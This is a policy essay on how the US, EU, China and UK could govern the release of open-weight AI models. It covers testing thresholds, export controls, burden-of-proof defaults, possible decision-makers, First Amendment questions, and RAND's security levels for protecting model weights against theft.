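In July 2024 NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, reported on whether the government should restrict open weights. It found too little evidence of marginal risk either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It added that a ban would prevent researchers and regulators from gathering the missing evidence. NTIA therefore recommended that the government keep the option to restrict later models and monitor them in three steps: collect evidence, compare it with thresholds, and act when a model crosses one.

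For each risk, officials would choose one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator and possible responses. Some indicators are technical, such as an AI agent's ability to affect things outside the computer it runs on, or how often a model makes up facts. Others are social, such as how many people use a system, or how easily someone could obtain the physical materials needed for an attack.

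NTIA treated leading indicators, which show what open-weight models will soon be able to do, as the most important, and the main one was the ability of the best closed models. A restriction works best before any open-weight model has the ability in question, so NTIA called the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open-weight model matching it the "policymaking runway". UK AISI's latest estimate of this gap for hacking is four to seven months. If officials needed two months to test a closed model and three more to write and enforce a rule, they would finish in time only if the runway was longer than five months.

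NTIA used a model's size and training compute only as a first filter. The executive order that commissioned NTIA's report defined the models of concern partly by size, with a minimum of tens of billions of weights. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet that definition, but it beat Llama 2 70B, which met it, on several benchmarks.

The possible responses ranged from controls on dangerous materials to a licensing scheme or a rule that certain models be offered only through hosted access. NTIA suggested that existing export law might authorize restrictions, but did not examine the question in detail. It also left the thresholds for others to set, and acknowledged that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks.

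The programme soon lost political support. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that had commissioned the report, which the law firm Linklaters describes as part of a lighter approach to regulation. That July, the Jerusalem Post reported on a White House plan that called for developers to make open-weight models freely available. The government does not appear to have published the indicators and thresholds that NTIA asked for.

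CAISI, the government's testing centre, still does part of the monitoring. It compares Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, which measures much the same thing as NTIA's runway. In May 2026 the government also signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that officials told CAISI in June to pause its public reports. But CAISI published results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so the pause was either short or incomplete.

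### The American testing framework of 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, officials must develop a classified test of models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency, the main US signals intelligence agency, must decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part of it authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

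The threshold is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". A company can ask whether its own model is covered, but outsiders can't check whether the threshold is set sensibly. Because the test measures hacking ability, a model that is dangerous only in biology might never reach the threshold.

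The order does not mention open weights. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, quotes an account of a 9 June meeting where Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, asked for an exemption. On 4 August, officials showed companies the finished framework, which exempted open models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defined a covered model as closed-source, with "state-of-the-art" abilities and "national security risks", but did not clearly define either term. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, confirmed the exemption with three people who knew the policy.

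The exemption looked temporary from the start. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told the same meeting they were considering adding open-weight models. On 13 August, 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), summarising a WIRED report, said officials would almost certainly add them within months. The framework would cover open models once they matched the frontier abilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) describes this as reversing, or at least softening, the early August position.

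One reason for the change was a concern that companies might avoid open models, even when they were cheaper, if only closed models could pass a government review. Some officials feared that this would discourage American firms from developing open models, though they recognised that a 30-day test could slow those firms down.

Since then, nobody outside the process has been able to confirm whether the change took effect. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government had not released the document. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models the framework covers as unanswered. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. The latest detailed accounts of its contents therefore date from August, and they describe an exemption for open models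 and a plan to end it for the most capable ones.

Even if officials have made the change, its effect depends on what counts as the same ability. GLM-5.3 matched closed flagship models in general ability but trailed them at hacking. An equally capable American open-weight model would meet a trigger based on general ability but probably not one based on hacking. Chinese developers are unlikely to volunteer in either case. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a policy adviser as saying that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models.

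### Export controls and the debate over Chinese models

The US government has stronger tools than voluntary testing, including export controls. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The models returned on 1 July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* attributes the decision to a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, and criticises the government for acting after deployment, without formal tests or an agreed threshold.

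Two weeks after that directive, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of government-vetted organisations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the company did so under pressure from the administration. This time the government intervened before general release, apparently without a formal order.

Neither case involved open weights, but an export rule could apply to them before publication. Uploading weights to a public website makes them available to foreigners, so a government that treats hosted access as an export could presumably treat the upload as one too. The rule would achieve little after publication. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risk from open weights, but only at particular chokepoints.

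American courts might also object. Just Security, a law and policy site, argues that the government could not lawfully require permission for every release unless an existing statute allowed it or Congress passed a new one. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, but recommends that any licensing scheme include protections for speech. A developer that wanted to publish weights could therefore challenge an order on grounds that matter less when a company only hosts a model.

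In July 2026 the US government considered measures against Chinese open-weight models. Some officials suggested they were about to impose export controls and other restrictions in retaliation for alleged distillation of American models, according to Tech Policy Press. Interconnects expected any new order to cover only Chinese models and their use by government. The administration was divided. David Sacks publicly supported open weights, while other officials accused Chinese companies of copying, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). American technology companies opposed restrictions in an open letter.

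The US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese open-weight models by mid-October. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, reports that it had not put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may supply to listed firms. It relied instead on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases, while American companies made their own models harder to distil.

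A ban prompted by distillation would have been a poor substitute for a capability threshold, because it would have covered a harmless model trained on Claude's output but not a dangerous one that a company had trained independently. It would also have done little to reduce misuse, as Amodei argued.

### The European Union

The EU has the most detailed published rules. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can then argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on factors such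 as its abilities and number of users.

If a model below the threshold has open weights and a free and open-source licence, its developer does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. A developer outside the EU also does not have to appoint a representative there. Developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

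Above the line, open-weight developers lose all those exemptions. Like closed developers, they must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and tampering, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The law doesn't forbid publishing such a model or require permission beforehand.

The compute threshold misses some models that deserve scrutiny. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. If each chip performed about 400 trillion calculations a second, a reasonable rate in practice, the total was about 3 × 10^24 calculations, less than a third of the EU's threshold. Yet OpenAI considered the model capable enough to need worst-case testing. Tech Policy Press would combine a compute threshold with tests of dangerous abilities and consider how the developer plans to release the model.

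These duties began on 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

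A recall order is of little use once people have downloaded the weights, and Özcan and colleagues conclude that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of open-weight models. The EU's most useful power over open weights is therefore to require early notice from developers. A developer usually knows how much computing a training run will use before it starts, so early notice could give the AI Office months to ask about release plans and prepare tests.

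### China

The Chinese government has supported open weights but has not promised to tolerate every release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that it has not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control. Some observers took President Xi Jinping's July 2026 call to encourage "open source and openness" as a decision in favour of open weights. Webster disagrees because Xi also asked in the same speech for stronger awareness of risk and for AI to remain secure and controllable, and because the phrase about openness dates from a 2017 plan, before large language models existed.

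China benefits considerably from open models, which bring Chinese technology into companies around the world, attract investment and talent to startups, and challenge the high prices of American competitors. Publishing weights also suits developers that lack the chips to serve many users themselves. Webster has no doubt that Beijing could stop a Chinese company from publishing weights, through the law or otherwise. He therefore infers that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

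He does not expect political dissent to change their minds. Running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, and anyone using one to organise opposition would still have to reach people over monitored platforms that check identities. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could change their minds, though it evidently had not done so by August.

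Two months later, on 16 October, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

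The draft would not affect weights already online. The simplified process suggests that a developer might need a licence before publishing a new model that contains a listed technology, if officials count a worldwide upload as an export. That would give Beijing a formal checkpoint before release, though approval under the simplified process could be routine. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

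Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, with its reduced cyber training, eight days after the draft appeared. That was probably too soon for the draft to have caused the change, but Moonshot may have known what officials were worried about.

### The United Kingdom

The UK monitors open weights through UK AISI, which repeats its comparisons of models' hacking abilities as new models appear but has no legal power to block a release.

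Its assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI shows how quickly government testers can produce useful evidence. The two institutes published it within about two weeks of the model's launch. They called it preliminary, and it covered only hacking, but a government that wanted to intervene would have had results in time.

### Could any of them act before publication?

| System | Trigger | Evidence | Power over unpublished weights | Speed |
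|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing framework | Classified level of hacking ability; open models exempt in August 2026, with a plan to include the strongest | Classified tests | None; developers volunteer | Up to 30 days |
| US export controls | No published level; officials decide case by case | A jailbreak report in the Anthropic case | Could probably require a licence, subject to challenge in court | Immediate, once officials decide |
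| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 training calculations, or designation by the Commission | Developers' tests and reports, and the AI Office's own evaluations | Duties before release, but no approval; restriction, withdrawal or recall once a model is on the market | Early notice, probably slow enforcement |
| Chinese draft controls | A listed technology | Not yet clear | Possibly a licence before release, as well as informal pressure | Unknown |
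| UK AISI | None | Its own tests | None | About two weeks for preliminary hacking tests |

Suppose a developer hosts a new model today and plans to publish its weights in two weeks, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. UK AISI and CAISI could probably finish a first set of hacking tests in that time. An American review that took the full 30 days would end 16 days after the weights were published, unless the developer had volunteered the model earlier or agreed to wait. The European Commission would have known about the model for months if it was above the compute threshold, but would have little time to evaluate the finished version and argue with the developer about the results. The US government could issue an export order overnight, but only if officials had already decided that the model was too dangerous, and they have no public standard for deciding that.

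All of these governments would do better if developers had to submit the final weights for testing some weeks before publication and could not publish until the tests were finished. Testing for biological risks would take longer than testing for hacking, because studies with human participants take months. This requirement would leave open whether governments should also have the power to refuse permission to publish.

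Governments also have less power over developers abroad. An American order binds American companies, and the EU can fine a foreign developer only if it can reach the company's money or European business. The leading open-weight models come mainly from China, so the Chinese government is best placed to stop one before release. NTIA recognised in 2024 that restrictions on weights would depend heavily on agreement between countries. The United States and Britain have cooperated on testing Chinese models but have no agreement with China on which test results should stop a release.

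## Who should decide on release, and who must prove what?

Even if governments agreed on which test results should stop a release, some models' results would still be inconclusive. A release policy therefore needs to specify who decides and what the default is in such cases. These choices are separate. Whether the decision belongs to a company's managers or a government agency, the default could be to withhold a model unless it is shown to be safe, or to allow its release unless it is shown to be dangerous.

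### How the default can decide the outcome

The rule "release unless shown dangerous" puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to stop publication, while "withhold unless shown safe" puts it on the developer.

Suppose publishing a model brings 10 units of benefit but might lead to a disaster that does 1,000 units of harm. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected value of publishing is 10 − 1,000p. This is zero when p is 1 percent, so the developer should publish if p is lower and withhold the model if p is higher.

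To estimate p, the developer runs n independent trials that each imitate a release. A new team receives the weights and tries to do what would cause the disaster, and the trial counts as a failure if the team succeeds. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5 percent, and solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. The developer therefore needs about 300 trials with no failures to show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 1 percent.

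After 50 clean trials, the upper bound is still about 6 percent, which is too high to show that the model is safe. But to show with the same confidence that p is above 1 percent, at least 3 of the 50 trials would have to fail. Anything between those results leaves the decision to the default:

| Result of the trials | Release unless shown dangerous | Withhold unless shown safe |
|---|---|---|
| 50 trials, no failures | Publish | Withhold |
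| 50 trials, 2 failures | Publish | Withhold |
| 50 trials, 3 failures | Withhold | Withhold |
| 300 trials, no failures | Publish | Publish |

Two failures in 50 trials suggest a probability of about 4 percent. At that probability, publishing would be worth −30, yet the permissive rule still allows it. The strict rule, by contrast, would withhold a harmless model that had passed 200 trials. Lowering the required level of confidence from 95 to 50 percent would cut the number of clean trials needed from about 300 to about 70.

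Even 300 trials may be far too few. If 1,000 people would attempt an attack after the release, and each trial represents only one of them, each person's chance of success has to be below about 1 in 100,000 to keep the chance that any of them succeeds under 1 percent. Showing that would take about 300,000 trials without a success. Nobody will run that many, so evidence that the release won't lead to the worst disasters has to come from other sources, such as domain tests showing that the model lacks a skill every attacker would need.

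### The case for permission by default

Ben Brooks, who used to lead public policy at the open-model developer Stability AI, argues in AI Frontiers that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable after weighing the benefits and less burdensome measures would not work. He also wants a minimum level of confidence in the evidence, because people often base calls for restriction on speculative projections. He points out that society would not accept limits on speech, groceries or electricity without specific evidence of harm. If the best models stay behind paywalls, he expects "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies have to rent essential technology from a few companies.

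But low confidence does not make a risk smaller. If half of the experts put the chance of disaster at zero and the other half at 10 percent, the average is 5 percent, and the expected harm in the example is 50, the same as if they had all agreed on 5 percent. Brooks also made his judgment that the best models gave malicious users only negligible advantages in August 2025. Less than a year later, an open-weight model matched a closed one that OpenAI had treated as a serious cyber risk.

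A purely permissive rule also rewards developers for not testing, since a company that runs no tests will find no evidence of danger. To address this, Brooks would, if necessary, require developers to obtain third-party evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes such as CAISI, and document their reasons for publishing. The developer would have to produce the evidence, and the government would have to show that it justified a restriction.

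### Withholding until the developer is confident

Barrett, Newman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, put more of the burden on developers. Their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) advises a company to offer a model in hosted or otherwise controlled form first, and to publish the weights only if no substantial harm emerges over a sufficient time and the company is sufficiently confident that it can manage the risks, including misuse. The researchers expect this confidence to be hardest to reach for the most capable models, which should get the longest and deepest testing. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a similar sequence, ending in publication if the developer is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

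The Berkeley guidance is voluntary and does not define "sufficient", so two developers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers can still provide many benefits of openness while they wait, such as by publishing more information about a model or releasing the weights of a smaller one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI more capable than humans, goes further in its *NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), arguing that a developer should publish weights only if it can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. Like David Krueger, MIRI argues that no existing method can reliably rule out a dangerous ability. Together, these claims amount to a ban on publishing any model powerful enough to cause concern. MIRI accepted that consequence for sufficiently powerful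 models, though it thought the models of early 2024 probably did not pose catastrophic risks.

### A burden that rises with capability

A policy can scale the burden of proof with a model's possible harm instead of choosing one default for every model. In the example, the number of clean trials needed is roughly three times the ratio of possible harm to benefit. If the possible harm is 100 instead of 1,000, about 30 trials are enough, and if it is 10,000, the developer needs about 3,000. Weak models would face almost no burden, and models that could contribute to a pandemic would face one that few developers could meet.

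In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel propose release tiers with a rising burden of proof, and suggest that some weights might eventually go only to verified users for approved purposes. They object that developers now decide alone and without shared standards. OpenAI stress-tested gpt-oss before publishing it, but within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

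California's legislature passed a rule of this kind in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. Senate Bill 1047 covered only models trained with very large amounts of computing and models of equivalent capability. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* explains that the bill would have required developers to certify that they had reasonably excluded certain extreme abilities, such as enabling biological weapons capable of mass casualties. Developers that could not certify this would have had to add precautions against dangerous use, which would probably have been impossible for published weights. The bill's standard was easier to meet than MIRI's, because "reasonably" excluding a danger does not require proof that the danger is absent.

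### Six possible decision-makers

Whichever default applies, someone has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient. The ratings below are rough and depend on how well a government or company designs each decision-making body.

| Decision-maker | Expertise | Conflict of interest | Speed | Legitimacy | Reach over foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's management | Knows the model best | Severe | Days | Weak | None |
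| Developer's internal committee | Almost as good | Severe, unless members are independent | Days or weeks | Weak | None |
| Outside auditors | High, if they can pay specialists | Moderate if developers pay them | Weeks | Moderate, higher with a government licence | Any developer that wants a certificate |
| Licensing agency | Uneven | Political pressure and lobbying | Weeks or months | Strong, if the law and the standard are public | Mainly through access to its market |
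| Courts | Low on technical questions | Very low | Often years | Strong | Limited |
| International body | Can draw on many countries | Rivalry between governments | Slow to set up | Depends on its members' consent | Widest, among member countries |

A developer's commercial interest can distort its decision in either direction. A company that sells hosted access loses money by publishing weights, while one that attracts customers through open weights loses customers by withholding them. An internal committee helps only if it can overrule the people who want the release, but DeepSeek's, for example, includes members of the product team. MIRI also objects that a company should not impose extreme risks on a public that has not consented to them, an objection that better internal procedures would not answer.

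Outside auditors can reduce the conflict of interest. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on developing and deploying advanced AI can be independently verified and audited. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, proposes in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government license private auditors to do this. Private auditors could offer higher salaries than a government agency and buy computing power faster. Ball also thinks foreign governments would accept their findings more readily than an American agency's. Separate auditors could specialise in cyber and biological risks. The government could make certification compulsory, or reward it with contracts or protection from some lawsuits.

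Ball acknowledges the objection that these auditors would at first only check whether a company had followed its own safety policy. He replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent standard, and that the auditors would learn how by working inside the companies. His plan also certifies companies rather than individual models, partly because companies produce many models and may soon update them continuously. This is another weakness for open weights. A company could pass its audit in January and publish a dangerous model in March, and withdrawing its certificate would not recall the files, so open-weight releases would need their own check.

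Auditors also need protection from the companies they examine. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral board to decide who gets early access to a model, because testers may otherwise fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. The same board could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund.

A licensing agency has a stronger claim to decide for the public, but it needs a published standard. In June 2026, after the US government restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Ball wrote that officials did not seem to know what would satisfy them. He predicted they would therefore answer "no" to every request for general release. That was too pessimistic, since Anthropic's models returned at the start of July, but an agency without a standard does tend to choose whichever answer seems safest for itself. The Center for American Progress's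 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the later framework, which the government finalised without publishing, as voluntary "in name only".

Ball also doubts the government's expertise. He reports that officials appointed a head of CAISI who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, then dismissed that person within days. CAISI's tests of Chinese models show that government staff can still do some of the technical work, though mostly on hacking.

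An agency also needs a rule for missed deadlines. If silence counts as permission, a developer can publish whenever the agency is overloaded, but if it counts as refusal, a short-staffed agency can block harmless models without giving a reason. The rule could treat silence as permission for models weaker than those already available for download, and as refusal for models that surpass them in a dangerous area.

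International bodies could have the widest reach, including over Chinese developers. Petropoulos and colleagues mention the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose scientific board assesses how new technologies affect chemical weapons treaties. A similar board for AI could publish a common assessment of a model within weeks, but each government would still have to act on it. A body that could veto releases would need the consent of both China and the United States.

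The best arrangement is probably for developers to run the tests, independent auditors to check them, and an agency to have the power to refuse publication only for the most capable models. Courts would review refusals. This would be slower than leaving the decision to the developer, but only for the few models where a mistake could do great harm.

### Could large companies capture the agency?

Open-weight developers are especially exposed to regulatory capture. As AI Frontiers points out, a closed developer controls its model and can comply with licence conditions and export controls, while an open-weight developer cannot control the copies of its model. Regulators also tend to judge reasonable care by industry practice, which closed companies have mostly set. Ball's proposal, for example, would start from the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

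These companies are already trying to influence the rules. OpenAI published its own plan for federal regulation in June 2026, the same week that its head, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Ball, who had joined OpenAI by July, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" that month because he thinks they discourage investment in advanced models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) disputes this. An agency that accepted Ball's claim might refuse to license a harmless open-weight model to protect closed developers' revenue. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, is similarly suspicious of Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model.

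None of this shows that the tests are unnecessary, since a company can profit from a rule that also prevents harm. Companies with an interest in open weights, such as Nvidia, lobby too. Without an agency, the decision stays with the developers, who have the largest conflict of interest. But a captured agency could stop a developer's competitors from publishing, which the developer could not do alone.

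The law could limit that danger by allowing the agency to consider only specified kinds of severe harm, and not the effect on other companies' investment. It could also require the agency to publish its standard and give written reasons for each refusal. Exempting less capable models, as Dario Amodei proposes, would protect most startups and universities. These measures would not help much if the standard required safeguards that only a host can provide, so the agency should also accept evidence that a model is too weak to need those safeguards.

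### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a developer could challenge a refusal to allow release under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power over speech. Courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. If weights counted as speech, the default would shift towards "release unless shown dangerous", and the government would have to justify each restriction.

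Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment constrains how far the government can limit the publication and use of open models. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that AI output is protected because people have a right to receive information. He adds that companies exercise protected editorial judgement when they choose training data and design guardrails. Both of his arguments also apply to hosted models, so they do not by themselves establish a right to publish weight files.

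The argument about the files comes from court cases on computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, needed government permission to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code, the version of the program that people write and read, was expressive because cryptographers use it to explain ideas to one another. The court later withdrew the opinion and the government settled, but people still cite the case for the slogan "code is speech".

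Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replies that weights are different because they are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and people use them to run a model, not to communicate. He borrows the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock, which is not speech even if handing it to someone is the best way to explain it. Scientific data can be just as unreadable, but Rozenshtein answers that weights are mainly used to make a computer act, not to describe the world. He allows some exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest AI regulation, though even then the government could win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message.

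A federal appeals court moved closer to Rozenshtein's view in February 2026, in a case about computer files for 3D-printed guns. The Third Circuit held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not if the code is purely functional. Judges have to consider the code's technical form, who uses it to communicate with whom, and for what purpose. The company, Defense Distributed, lost because it had not explained what its files expressed. Under this test, a researcher who shares weights so that colleagues can study them might have a better claim than a company that distributes them as a product.

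The law remains unsettled. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reports that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection because the court accepted that some code is covered. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether communicative code is covered without further signs of expressiveness. The company is challenging a New Jersey law, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). By then the company had been fighting the state for more than eight years, which shows how slowly courts can settle such questions.

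Even if weights received some protection, a safety rule could survive a court challenge. According to Lawfare, courts would probably ask whether the rule serves an important public interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. A rule like California's should pass, even if it stopped a developer from releasing a model that had helped testers design a biological weapon. It might fail if officials rejected safety certificates without reading them, or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet. An American agency that demanded 300,000 clean trials would therefore invite a legal challenge, and would find it easier to defend a rule that accepted worst-case tests showing a model far below expert level.

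## Does withholding work if the weights can be stolen?

Withholding a model's weights protects only against people who cannot get them another way. Outsiders could steal the files, an employee could post them online, or a rival could train its own model on the hosted version's answers.

Stealing a model is far cheaper than building one. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who had the weights needed little more than the computing power to run them, which cost less than half a cent per 750 words, approximately.

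### Who ends up with a stolen model

A government that steals weights secretly has good reason to keep them to itself, since publishing them would reveal the theft and help its enemies. It might use the model for espionage or weapons research, or to help its companies catch up, but the theft would not help an amateur who wants to make a pathogen. Criminals may also keep a stolen model for their own attacks, but if they sell copies, any buyer might post the files.

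An insider who posts the weights publicly does the most damage, because the result is the same as an open release. An accidental exposure, such as a copy on an unprotected server, could have any of these outcomes, depending on who finds it first.

RAND counts one known case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model leaked irreversibly. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week the files were on public file-sharing networks. In January 2024 the head of Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a Mistral model. Both developers had given copies to outsiders. Letting vetted users run a model on the developer's servers is therefore much safer than giving them the files.

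Thefts by states are harder to count. RAND notes that most of the skilled, persistent groups behind such operations go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said most of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. The short list of known leaks is therefore weak evidence that theft is rare, and a developer may believe it is withholding a model that a foreign government already has.

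### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defined five security levels according to the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random | Ordinary company security, such as regular updates, multifactor login and limits on who can open sensitive files |
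| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or look for easy targets | Weights kept only on guarded servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access for few people, through software that makes copying difficult; a programme to detect insider threats; two independent layers of defence |
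| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware that limits how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while chips are using them, four layers of defence |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network except where customers use the model, safeguards equivalent to those for top-secret material, eight layers of defence |

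The security level a developer needs depends on why it is withholding the model. If it fears that amateurs will use the model to make biological weapons, the worst outcome is a public leak, so it needs protection against insiders and criminals, which begins at SL3. If it fears that a hostile government will get the model, it needs SL4 or SL5.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 protections would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to the weights, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable.

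In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the top security level, impossible to achieve. It did not think that anyone could use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that developers could now use proven technology to build very secure facilities for running models. But such facilities would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for SL5.

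A hosted model with millions of customers cannot run under such restrictions. A developer that doesn't deploy its model at all can protect the weights much better than one that hosts it, but it gives up the benefits of hosting, including what it would learn from real use.

### What level do developers meet?

No leading developer appears to have announced which of RAND's levels its systems met in 2026. *Security*, a talk from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that this information is not public and that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops. A company that allowed this would not meet even SL2, which requires it to keep weights only on servers.

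Eleven of the twelve developer safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 include measures to protect weights; the exception is that of the South Korean company Naver. Anthropic's 2025 standard for models such as Claude Opus 4 aimed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders, but not states that specifically targeted the company. This is close to SL3. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommends about SL2 for models that could give serious help with hacking or weapons, but RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, who could leak such a model to the public. 程 reports that DeepSeek's December 2026 policy also promises protection against theft and unauthorised release. DeepSeek usually publishes its weights, but it needs this protection for any models it withholds.

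These goals may also become harder to meet. RAND defined its levels by which attackers they can stop, so a company's unchanged protections can fall to a lower level as attackers improve. IFP, an American think tank that has proposed a national effort to reach SL5, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. A criminal group in 2026 can use models that are far better at hacking than any that existed when RAND drew up its lists of protections.

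The clearest recent sign that Anthropic's security needed improvement is its decision to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The delay runs from November to January, lasts at least six weeks, and is meant mainly to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

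*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, and will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. 第一财经's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That number could reflect a thorough search as much as weak systems.

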